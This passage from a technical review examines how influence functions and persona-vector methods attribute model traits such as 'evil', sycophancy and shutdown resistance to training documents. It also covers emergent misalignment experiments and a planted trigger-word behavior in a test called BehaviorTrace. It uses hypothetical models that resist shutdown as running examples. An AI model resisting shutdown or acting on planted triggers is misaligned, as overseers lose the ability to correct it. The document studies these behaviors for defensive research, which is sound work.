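A rate gradient requires many sampled answers and a label for each. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues instead replace the completion with a direction inside the model that represents a trait. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products measures how far the activations lie along that direction.

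One kind of direction is a persona vector. Zeng and colleagues describe the standard recipe: instruct a model to show a trait, instruct it not to, average the activations over each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other. With v as the direction and a(x; θ) as the activations on a text x, the target in Concept Influence is

f_v(x) = v · a(x; θ)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. A document scores high if training on it would move the model's activations on the test text further along the direction for, say, "evil".

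Kowal and colleagues also show how two much faster methods follow from this one. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves a product of two gradients. Dropping the terms that connect activations to parameters leaves the direction multiplied by the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the activations. Two further substitutions give the fast methods:

- **Projection Difference** replaces that gradient with a difference in activations: those on the document's answer minus those on the answer the model itself would have given.
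- **Vector Filter** drops the model's own answer and measures only how far the document's activations lie along the direction.

On 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. Vector Filter and Projection Difference both work on the base model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning. But they measure how much a document resembles a trait and leave out how training on it would change the parameters. Vector Filter can give a high score to text that the model would have written anyway and has little to learn from.

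### Results for "evil" and sycophancy

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and faulty solutions to school math problems from GSM8K. Half of each dataset was benign. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained. An AI judge scored the retrained models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

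In tests of "evil" on Qwen, removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the score, and Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could make the model more "evil" than training on all of them. According to a summary of *Concept Influence*, the score rose from about 1 with the full insecure code dataset to about 10 with the selected part.

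For sycophancy on Qwen, both Concept Influence and Projection Difference beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so comparing a document with the model's own answer helped isolate what was new. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods for both traits. Insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so there was little for any method to find.

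The shortcuts were less dependable when the training data looked unlike the behavior. The faulty mathematics, for example, does not read as evil, even if training on a lot of it makes a model worse in other ways. On that data, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than ordinary influence functions.

One test answer shows how scoring a single completion can go wrong. In it, the model recommended violent revenge with a black-market weapon, but also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime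 highest. Removing groups selected with Concept Influence also changed the "evil" score more than removing those selected with ordinary influence functions.

The advantage was smaller on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, 2 to 3 percent of them toxic. Training on the full set raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Vector Filter did best overall. Training on only the 5 percent of data it ranked safest also produced an instruction-following score of 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better when they kept more than 10 percent.

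For both ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence, the researchers used the top one or top five of the fine-tuned model's answers, as ranked by the judge for the trait. Ordinary influence functions measured the loss on those answers, while Concept Influence measured the activation along a direction. Neither target included typical answers or subtracted what harmful and harmless answers share, so these experiments do not compare a direction with a rate. The results are good evidence that a direction works better than the loss on a few extreme answers, but a centered rate gradient might work as well as the direction.

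### Whether the direction is the disposition

A model's average activation along a direction can rise while the rate of the behavior falls. Suppose a model refuses shutdown 40 percent of the time, and its activations along a "defiance" direction average 1.0 when it refuses and 0 when it complies. The overall average is 0.40. Training on a document then makes refusals rarer but more vehement, so that the model refuses 35 percent of the time, with an average activation of 1.4 when it does. The overall average rises to 0.49 even though the disposition has weakened. Concept Influence is even less directly related to the rate because it measures activations on fixed answers. It estimates how the model's internal response to an "evil" text would change, not how often the model would write one.

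The direction could still be part of the disposition's causal basis, the property of the trained model that produces the behavior. Research on emergent misalignment provides good evidence for this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four models by changing individual features inside them as they ran. Steering made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning led to stronger "evil" behavior when the training data moved activations further along an "evil" direction.

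Blocking a persona direction during fine-tuning reduces misalignment but does not eliminate it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing such a direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 percent when training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and from 21.4 to 9.8 percent when it adjusted all the model's parameters. Between a third and a half of the behavior survived, so some of it must have had another basis. In related work that the paper cites, fine-tuning on insecure code engaged the persona direction when training adjusted only added parameters but not when it adjusted all parameters, although the data were identical. A document's score along that direction could therefore be informative for one training method and useless for the other.

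How researchers find the direction matters too. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable signal in a model's activations may have no causal connection to what the model does. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the directions that best detect truthfulness and sentiment with those that best change them. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The better directions for steering were closer to a simple difference between average activations, which is how researchers build persona vectors. This favors persona vectors over trained detectors as targets, although neither truthfulness nor sentiment is a character trait like "evil".

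Choosing the wrong trait can also hide a risk. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used directions for eight traits to compare two sets of training texts that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. One set scored higher on sycophancy for every fact but tended to score lower on "evil" and callousness. A developer who checked only for "evil" would have considered that set safer and missed its higher sycophancy scores.

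The standard method doesn't produce a usable direction for some traits. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples, so they had to take one from a fine-tuned version of the model. They also found that nine traits useful for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already so strong in both of their models that steering barely increased them. A rate can be measured in all these cases, so it is the better standard for judging whether a direction is a good substitute. Vetter and colleagues' work shows why the check has to include retraining. Steering controlled misalignment, but fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably produce it, while fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did.

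## Checking whether a score predicts what retraining would do

An influence score for the right target can still be wrong, because the formula only estimates the result of retraining. The estimate is usually close for simple statistical models, but for neural networks it often differs from the actual result, and sometimes the two are uncorrelated.

### Three assumptions behind the formula

The formula's derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, that training reached it, and that removing one document moves it only slightly. These assumptions are reasonable for logistic regression (a simple classifier) with a penalty on large parameters. Bae, Ng and colleagues compared scores with retraining for such a model in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) and found that the two agreed closely.

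Large networks violate all three assumptions. Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and the one training reaches depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The effect of a small change to the data can also grow over thousands of later training steps.

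The Hessian of a large network may have no usable inverse, because the loss is almost flat in most directions and curves downward in some. Researchers therefore replace it with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation without downward curvature, and λ is a damping term that adds the same small curvature in every direction. Grosse and colleagues used this version for their language models. The replacement makes the calculation possible but changes what the score estimates.

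### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues traced the disagreement by moving from true retraining to the formula in five steps:

1. Retrain from the finished parameters instead of the original random ones. The resulting difference is the warm-start gap.
2. Add a penalty for moving far from the finished parameters, which has the same effect as damping. This produces the proximity gap.
3. Stop trying to fit the data better, and try instead to preserve the finished model's predictions. This produces the non-convergence gap.
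4. Replace the network's response with a linear approximation, which introduces linearization error.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately, which introduces solver error.

The analysis covered networks for tabular data, images and text. The first three steps caused most of the disagreement, and the last two usually contributed at most a tenth as much. In a small language model, stopping training early caused the largest part.

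The researchers also deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from the training data of five networks that classified handwritten digits. The correlation between the scores and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the networks. Retraining from the finished parameters gave correlations between −0.28 and 0.51. But when the researchers made only the first three changes, without the linear approximation, the correlations rose to between 0.81 and 0.99. Twenty deletions give only a rough estimate of any one correlation, but the correlation rose in all five networks.

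### The proximal Bregman response

The quantity that the scores tracked so well is the proximal Bregman response. With θ_s as the finished parameters, it is the solution to

θ(ε) = argmin_θ [ (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θ_s) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖² ]

where argmin means the parameters that make the expression smallest. The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from the finished model's output. The second term rewards a higher loss on document z, and the third penalizes distance from the finished parameters. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to removing the document.

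The response describes how the finished model would change if someone made it fit one document less well while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. This is closer to making the model forget the document than to having trained it without the document.

When a score and retraining disagree, the score is sometimes the better measure. The earlier toy model learns the mean of nine zeros and one 10, so its optimum is 1. Suppose training stops at 0.6. If a researcher then deletes the 10 and trains to convergence, the model moves to 0, an apparent effect of −0.6. But more training on all ten points would have moved it to 1, so deleting the 10 changes the converged result by −1. The formula, applied at 0.6, predicts −0.94. Bae and colleagues argue that scores can be more useful than retraining in such cases, because retraining mixes the effect of the deletion with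 the effect of longer training.

In other cases the score misses a cause completely. Suppose only one document affects a parameter, which starts at 0. Training on the document moves the parameter to 5, where the model fits the document perfectly. Without the document, the parameter would have stayed at 0, so the effect of removal is −5. But the gradient of the document's loss is zero at 5, so the document's score is zero too. Retraining without the document from the finished parameters would also show no effect, because nothing in the remaining data moves the parameter back. A language model rarely fits a document this exactly, but a damped score could still be far too small.

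The same problem arises when a document matters because it changed what the model learned later. An early story about a defiant computer might change how a model learns from thousands of later texts. Once those texts have made the disposition stable, a calculation that preserves the model's other predictions also preserves most of the disposition. The proximal Bregman response can be good enough for finding mislabeled examples, one of the uses Bae and colleagues recommend, but it cannot establish a but-for claim, which concerns a training run that never included the document.

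### How long a prediction lasts

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, gave a partly different account. They proved that the formula doesn't need the training loss to have a single lowest point. If the Hessian is invertible and the gradient is zero at the finished model, a slightly different training loss also has a zero-gradient point nearby, which the formula approximates. But retraining may not lead there, because two training runs that differ only in the weight of one document can drift so far apart that a linear approximation no longer describes the difference.

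The researchers continued training a BERT language model that classified sentences by sentiment. They lowered the weight of one training example at a time, kept the order of the data fixed, and compared the resulting changes in loss with the influence scores. The correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. They concluded that scores can predict the effects of limited fine-tuning but not of retraining from scratch.

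Schioppa and colleagues connect this drift to linearization error, which Bae and colleagues found to be small. The two findings are compatible because Bae and colleagues measured that error with penalties that kept the model close to its finished state. Ordinary retraining has no such penalties, so the two runs can drift apart.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) tries to improve the estimate by replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance, which measures how quantities vary together across parameter settings near the trained ones. It reports state-of-the-art results in predicting retraining experiments. But the calculation is still local, so it could miss a document that mattered mainly early in training.

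### One dataset, many possible models

Retraining on the same data can produce a different model, because the starting parameters and data order are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the trained model as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing a document changes this distribution, and researchers can compare the distributions with and without the document in several ways. Mean influence is the difference between their averages, and variance influence is the difference in their spread. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the probability in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

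These measures can identify different documents. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another had the largest effect on the distribution of predictions. Removing the second point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the researchers predicted which examples they could remove to reduce the variance with little change in the average, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

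Suppose every model trained with a certain document resists shutdown about 30 percent of the time. Without the document, half the models resist 10 percent of the time and half resist 50 percent. The average rate is the same either way, so a marginal claim that the document changes the average would be false. But the document greatly affects which rates are likely for a developer who trains only one model.

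Randomness also means that measuring a small effect takes many training runs. Suppose the rate of resistance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and removing a document lowers the average by 0.1 percentage points. A researcher would need 7,200 training runs with the document and 7,200 without it for that difference to equal twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". A score may still be a good estimate of the average effect if it fails to match a single retraining run, and a match with a single run is weak evidence in its favor.

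Their mathematics also gives the formula a better justification. Differentiating through every step of training directly measures how a document's weight affects the final parameters, but it takes a lot of computation. They proved that if the steps shrink suitably and training converges to a local minimum, the result of this differentiation approaches the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a regression experiment, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 90 percent late in training. The proof requires some technical conditions but not a unique optimum. It does not cover a model still far from a minimum, as a large language model may be when its developer stops training.

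### Removing a grammatical rule from the training text

Controlled experiments can test scores against a cause that the researchers already know. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published one on GPT-2-type language models. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical property, trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, and checked that only the first had learned the property. They then computed scores on the first model to see whether the highest-ranked sentences had that property. They did the same for facts in a second set of experiments.

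The researchers compared three methods, which differ mainly in how they approximate the Hessian. To isolate the property, they subtracted each training sentence's score for an incorrect test sentence from its score for the correct one. This cancels whatever the two test sentences have in common, which is also the purpose of centering a rate gradient. The table gives results for the models trained on the most text. Precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that had the property, and the table reports it for the best of the three methods.

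| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy with and without the removed text | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% and 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% and 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% and 54.0% | up to 51% |
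| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% and 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, general text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 18.8% and 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 20.5% and 17.3% | 26% |

As a baseline, Sindlinger and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. For reflexive pronouns, BM25 had a precision of 100 percent, compared with 30 percent for the best influence method. The two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so a search for "himself" finds the relevant text. BM25 also matched the best influence method on word order in questions but did worse on everything else, so influence scores contain information beyond shared words.

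A sentence without the property could still be relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both require matching a pronoun to a noun. Most of the highly ranked sentences without the full grammatical property contained a related construction. Precision may therefore understate how often the scores found useful text, but nobody retrained a model without those related sentences to check.

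The results for facts are harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the other high-ranking texts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored well partly because the method's gradient rescaling favors very short texts.

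The sentences that mentioned only one entity could be genuine causes. A model might learn that "Paris" is a common answer to questions about capitals without training on any text that states it is the capital of France. The retraining doesn't show whether these sentences mattered, because the researchers removed both kinds of sentence together for all but the most frequently mentioned entities. Removing them also had little effect overall. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model got only 261 facts right that the retrained model got wrong.

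Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed. They also chose properties that probably depend on particular sentences, which should make the causes easier to find. A disposition such as resistance to shutdown may have no comparable set of sentences to remove.

### Planting a behavior with rewards

Tracing a behavior is different in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small public model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to write the meaningless word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another meaningless word, "frobnitz". Ten fine-tuning examples introduced the behavior, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. Nautiyal released the experiment as a test called BehaviorTrace.

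The model was trained with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which it writes several answers to each prompt, here four, and learns to favor those that earn more reward than the others. Early in training, a randomly chosen half of the answers could earn a large bonus by containing "QZXBT". The answers that received the bonus were the known cause of the behavior. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing such answers and retraining lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers, chosen at random, had no effect.

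Nautiyal tested several methods that compare gradients. They did about as well as a control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, using no information about "QZXBT". About 40 percent of the answers the methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9 percent by chance. The control scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best method in two of the three runs.

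This happened because, in GRPO, a group whose four answers all earn the same reward has a gradient of zero, and the model learns nothing from it. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so steps with bonuses tended to have larger gradients. The methods had found the steps at which the model was learning rather than the answers that taught it the behavior. Among the early steps where learning did occur, every method was within about 3 percentage points of chance. This part of the test could not have shown a large effect, because Nautiyal stored one gradient for each step, and even a perfect ranking of steps could have beaten chance by only about 11 points.

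A further test used a separate gradient for each answer. It measured how often a method ranked an answer with "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group; random guessing would score 0.5. In one run, the best targeted method scored 0.669. Ranking answers by fluency, the average log-probability the model gave to their words, scored 0.724. By then, 82 to 93 percent of the model's answers contained "QZXBT", so the model gave answers without it a low probability. A method could therefore appear to detect the behavior when it was only detecting typical answers.

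After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the run:

| Run | Targeted gradient method | Gradient size only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Taken alone, the second run supports the conclusion that the direction of the gradient identifies the behavior and its size does not, but the first run supports the opposite. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the same model in the second run, the targeted method's result fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was not clearly different from chance.

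This last test used newly generated answers, not ones the model had trained on, so it is more about recognizing the behavior than finding its cause. Nautiyal also tried only one model and one planted word. The gradient of that word alone gave a more stable result. In all three runs it aligned with a target built from places where the model had written the word naturally, but not with one built by placing the word at the start of a reply. It may therefore be better to score the particular words that express a behavior than to score whole answers. It is unclear whether this would work for resistance to shutdown, which can take many forms and has no single telltale word.

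### Agreement between methods

A document's high score might seem more secure if several methods agree on it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven language models and five kinds of fine-tuning data. The methods draw on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and shared words.

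Methods from different groups agreed little. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods in the same group. Between groups, it exceeded 65 percent only for shared words and embeddings. These patterns changed little from one model to another.

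Even within the gradient group, agreement depends on the measure. Rankings from the influence function and from simpler gradient comparisons had almost no correlation on average, yet scores from either method could predict well which of two documents the other ranked higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this as evidence that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents. But their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so an exactly reversed ranking counts as perfectly predictable. Together, these results suggest that the methods agree on some queries and give nearly opposite rankings on others. That disagreement is serious for a causal claim, since a document would score as encouraging a behavior under one method and as discouraging it under the other.

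The study measures how much the methods agree, but it doesn't test whether they are accurate. BehaviorTrace shows that two gradient methods can share an error, because both may respond to gradient size. Agreement between a gradient method and a keyword search is less likely to come from a shared flaw in the gradients, but it could still result only from shared wording.

### Checks before trusting a score

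Researchers can detect some of these errors without retraining by comparing the scores with controls that have no connection to the behavior. For the shutdown reply, a researcher could rank the training sequences by gradient size alone, then by their scores for an unrelated reply, such as a recipe. If the Hal scene ranks near the top both times, its high score for the shutdown reply is little evidence of a specific connection to shutdown.

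A keyword search with the shutdown exchange as the query is another comparison that takes little compute. If it finds the same sequences as the influence function, the scores add little evidence beyond the shared words, and the case that those sequences are causes has to rest on other evidence. They could still be causes, since keyword search was entirely accurate for reflexive pronouns.

The researcher should also repeat the calculation on models trained with different random seeds and, if the target is a rate of behavior, on fresh samples of answers. Confidence intervals from a single run leave out the differences between runs. Repeating the pretraining of a large model is too expensive for most researchers, but repeating a fine-tuning run or training several smaller models is often possible. If a document's score is positive in one run and negative in another, neither run alone is good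 evidence that the document strengthened the disposition.

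## Adding scores across a group of documents

If a disposition depends on hundreds of documents, a researcher needs to know their group effect, which is the change in the target quantity from removing all of them and retraining the model. Researchers usually predict this effect by adding up the documents' influence scores. The prediction can be several times too small or too large even when every score is accurate.

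### Why the predictions add up

The influence function predicts that removing one document z changes the target by −I_f(z)/N. For a group S, the same derivation gives

predicted change = −(1/N) Σ_{z∈S} I_f(z)

Removing a group subtracts the sum of its members' losses from the training objective, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The predicted effect of removing a group is therefore the sum of the predicted effects of removing each member. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) describes this prediction as taking a tiny amount of weight away from every member and extrapolating linearly to full removal.

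True group effects are additive only if each document has the same effect whichever other documents are present. Nothing about retraining guarantees this.

### A behavior near its ceiling

Suppose 400 documents encourage a behavior, and the rate of the behavior with n of them in the dataset is

R(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = −4 + 0.02n

This is the logistic function of x, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The rate is 98.2 percent with all 400 documents (x = 4) and 1.8 percent with none of them (x = −4).

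At 98.2 percent the curve is almost flat, because the rate is close to its maximum. Its slope there is 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.0177. Each document adds 0.02 to x, so its score, scaled to the removal of one document, is about 0.00035. This estimate is accurate, since removing one document lowers the rate by about 0.00036. The 400 scores add up to a predicted fall of 14 percentage points, but removing all 400 documents lowers the rate by 96 points.

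The sum can also be too large. If the dataset held only 100 of these documents, the rate would be 11.9 percent, where the curve is still getting steeper. The 100 scores would then add up to a predicted fall of 21 points, which is more than the whole rate. The true fall would be 10 points.

Both errors disappear if the target is the log-odds of the behavior, log(R/(1 − R)), because the log-odds equal x. Each document adds exactly 0.02 to x whatever else is in the dataset, so removing all 400 lowers x by 8, from 4 to −4. Converting −4 back into a rate gives the correct 1.8 percent. The sum failed in this example only because the researcher measured the effects on the wrong scale.

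Switching from the rate to its log-odds takes no extra computation. By the chain rule, a document's score for the log-odds is its score for the rate divided by R(1 − R). Because R(1 − R) is the same for every document, the ranking does not change. Using the logarithm of the rate would not have helped, because it is also nearly flat near 100 percent. The scores would predict that log R falls by 0.14, but it actually falls by 4.

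With a real model, nobody knows beforehand whether effects add up in log-odds. A researcher would have to remove document groups of several sizes, retrain the model after each removal, and see whether the log-odds fall in a straight line as the groups get larger.

### Two documents that no scale can fix

Some interactions remain whatever the scale. Consider two documents, A and B, and two ways in which they might affect the rate of a behavior:

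| Documents in the dataset | Rate if either is enough | Rate if the behavior needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If either document is enough to produce the behavior, removing one changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are 0 and their sum is 0. Removing both, however, lowers the rate by 0.8. If the behavior needs both documents, removing either one lowers the rate by 0.8, so the two effects add up to 1.6, twice the effect of removing both.

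Changing the scale would replace 0.1 and 0.9 with other numbers, but the redundant documents' scores would still sum to zero, and the jointly necessary documents' scores would still sum to twice their total effect.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) report in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the effect of a group of related examples is generally at least as large as the sum of the individual effects. Redundant documents fit this pattern, but jointly necessary documents do not, so the sum is not a safe lower bound on the group's effect.

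### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a group effect among its members in shares that always add up. Imagine adding the documents to the dataset one at a time and recording how much each one raises the rate when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

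Here D is the full set of N documents, and v(S) is the rate after training on the subset S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in S arrive before document i.

Two documents can be added in only two orders. If A and B are redundant, whichever is added first contributes 0.8 and the other contributes nothing. If the behavior requires both, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.8. In both cases, each document contributes 0.8 in one order and 0 in the other, so its average contribution is 0.4.

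The shares add up to the correct total of 0.8 in both cases. In the example with the logistic curve, each of the 400 documents gets 0.24 percentage points, nearly seven times its influence score, for a total of 96 points.

However, two redundant documents get the same Shapley values as two jointly necessary ones. To remove the behavior, a developer would have to delete both of the redundant documents but only one of the jointly necessary ones. Similarly, the 400 stories about defiant computers would each get 0.1 points whether their effects built up gradually or appeared abruptly at the 200th story. One number per document cannot convey these differences, however the researcher calculates it.

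A score for each pair of documents can distinguish redundant documents from documents that are both needed to produce the behavior. The interaction between A and B is v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither). It is −0.8 when the documents are redundant and +0.8 when both are needed.

Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for most datasets because they require a trained model for every subset of the documents. Two documents require four models, and 400 require more than 10^120. Koh and colleagues point out that influence functions can approximate Shapley values, but the accuracy of the approximation then depends on how well influence functions predict the effects of groups.

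### How well sums matched retraining in 2019

Koh and colleagues tested those predictions on logistic regression models. Their five datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built about 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data, and retrained the model once without each group.

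The groups were meant to make the task hard. Some contained examples that shared a feature or came from one cluster of similar examples, and others contained examples with high scores for the same test case. Removing such a group should change a model far more than removing random examples.

The sums still ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 means two rankings agree completely). They usually had the right sign but were too small, often by a wide margin, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on a test example. In another test, on a language dataset grouped by the crowdworker who wrote each example, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86.

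Summed scores can have a high rank correlation with true effects and still be wrong about their size. For groups drawn from the 400 documents in the logistic example, the sums would rank every group correctly, giving a correlation of 1, but understate the largest effect by a factor of seven. Group size may also have raised the correlation in the experiment, since the largest groups had 100 times as many examples as the smallest and larger groups tend to have larger effects. The results are good evidence that sums can show which of two groups has the larger effect in a logistic regression, but they do not support using a sum to decide whether a disposition would survive the removal of a group.

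Koh and colleagues also proved that neither pattern has to hold. They compared the sums with the Newton approximation, which recalculates the curvature of the loss after removing the group. This approximation had closely matched retraining on most of their datasets. In one artificial dataset, they picked pairs of training points and a test case for which the sum and the Newton approximation were almost uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. In another, each group consisted of copies of a single point. The sums were always too small, but by factors that varied so much that a group with a low sum could have a large effect. They could not explain why the sums were so much more reliable on real datasets, and they left open whether the same would be true for neural networks.

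### Removing documents also removes curvature

The toy model that learns the mean of ten points shows how adding scores can underestimate a group's effect. Suppose nine points are at 10 and one is at 0, so the mean is 9. The influence function predicts that removing one of the 10s lowers the mean by 0.1, and the true fall is about 0.11. Adding the scores for all nine 10s predicts a fall of 0.9, but removing them all lowers the mean by 9, because only the 0 is left.

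Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for such cases. When a set S leaves the data for a regression with one coefficient, the coefficient falls by

W(S) / G(S)

W(S) is the total pull of the removed points on the coefficient, and G(S) is the curvature from the remaining points. In the toy model, each of the nine removed 10s lies 1 above the mean, so W is 9. The one remaining point has a curvature of 1, so G is 1 and the coefficient falls by 9/1 = 9. The influence function divides by the full dataset's curvature of 10 instead, which gives 0.9. The total pull and the curvature lost are both sums over the removed points, but the ratio W(S)/G(S) is not.

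This matters most for near-duplicates. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that if a linear regression has c identical copies of a point, then

(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

where h is the leverage of each copy, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point pulls the model's prediction toward its own label. In the toy model every point has a leverage of 1/10. For the nine 10s, the formula gives 9 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 81, so removing all of them has 81 times the effect of removing one. As ch approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. The copies then supply nearly all the evidence on some question, and when they are gone almost nothing holds the model in place.

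The exact effect of removing the copies is the first-order sum multiplied by 1/(1 − ch), which is also the series

1 + ch + (ch)² + (ch)³ + …

The influence function keeps only the first term of the series, 1. A second-order method also keeps the second term, ch, which can at most double the estimate. For the nine 10s, this raises the predicted fall from 0.9 to 1.71, while the actual fall is 9. Reaching 90 percent of the true effect would take 22 terms.

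An earlier correction, in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019), instead keeps the total weight of the data constant, so the remaining examples gain the weight that the removed ones lose. This divides the first-order estimate by 1 − p, where p is the group's share of the data. In the toy model, this division alone gives the right answer, 0.9/0.1 = 9, because every point has the same curvature. A few hundred documents are such a small share of a language model's training text that the division changes almost nothing.

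The rest of the correction is proportional to

p/(1 − p) · (Id − H⁻¹H_S)

where Id is the identity matrix and H_S is the average Hessian over the group. It compares the group's curvature with that of the whole dataset and disappears when the two match.

In logistic regression on handwritten digits, the corrected estimates correlated much more strongly with the results of retraining than the original estimates did. The correction raised the correlation by more than 55 percent when Basu and colleagues removed half the training data, and by at least 15 percent at every group size when they removed groups taken from a single class. But on a small neural network, both the original and the corrected estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

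### A pairwise term for the target

Additivity can also fail when the parameters move exactly as predicted. In the logistic example, each document shifts x by 0.02 regardless of the others, and the error comes entirely from treating a curved target as a straight line. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects this second error by including the target's curvature.

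Let δ be the change in the parameters when a group S is removed. To second order, the target changes by

f(θ* + δ) − f(θ*) ≈ ∇f(θ*)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ

where H_f is the matrix of the target's second derivatives. The influence function supplies an estimate of δ. Each document z_i contributes a shift of u_i/N, where u_i = H⁻¹∇L(z_i, θ*), and the shifts add up. Substituting their sum for δ gives

predicted change = −(1/N) Σ_i I_f(z_i) + (1/2N²) Σ_i Σ_j u_iᵀH_f u_j

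The first part is the sum of the individual scores. The double sum runs over every pair of documents in the group. It counts each pair of different documents twice, and only these pairs represent interactions. It also includes each document paired with itself, which corrects the estimate for that document alone.

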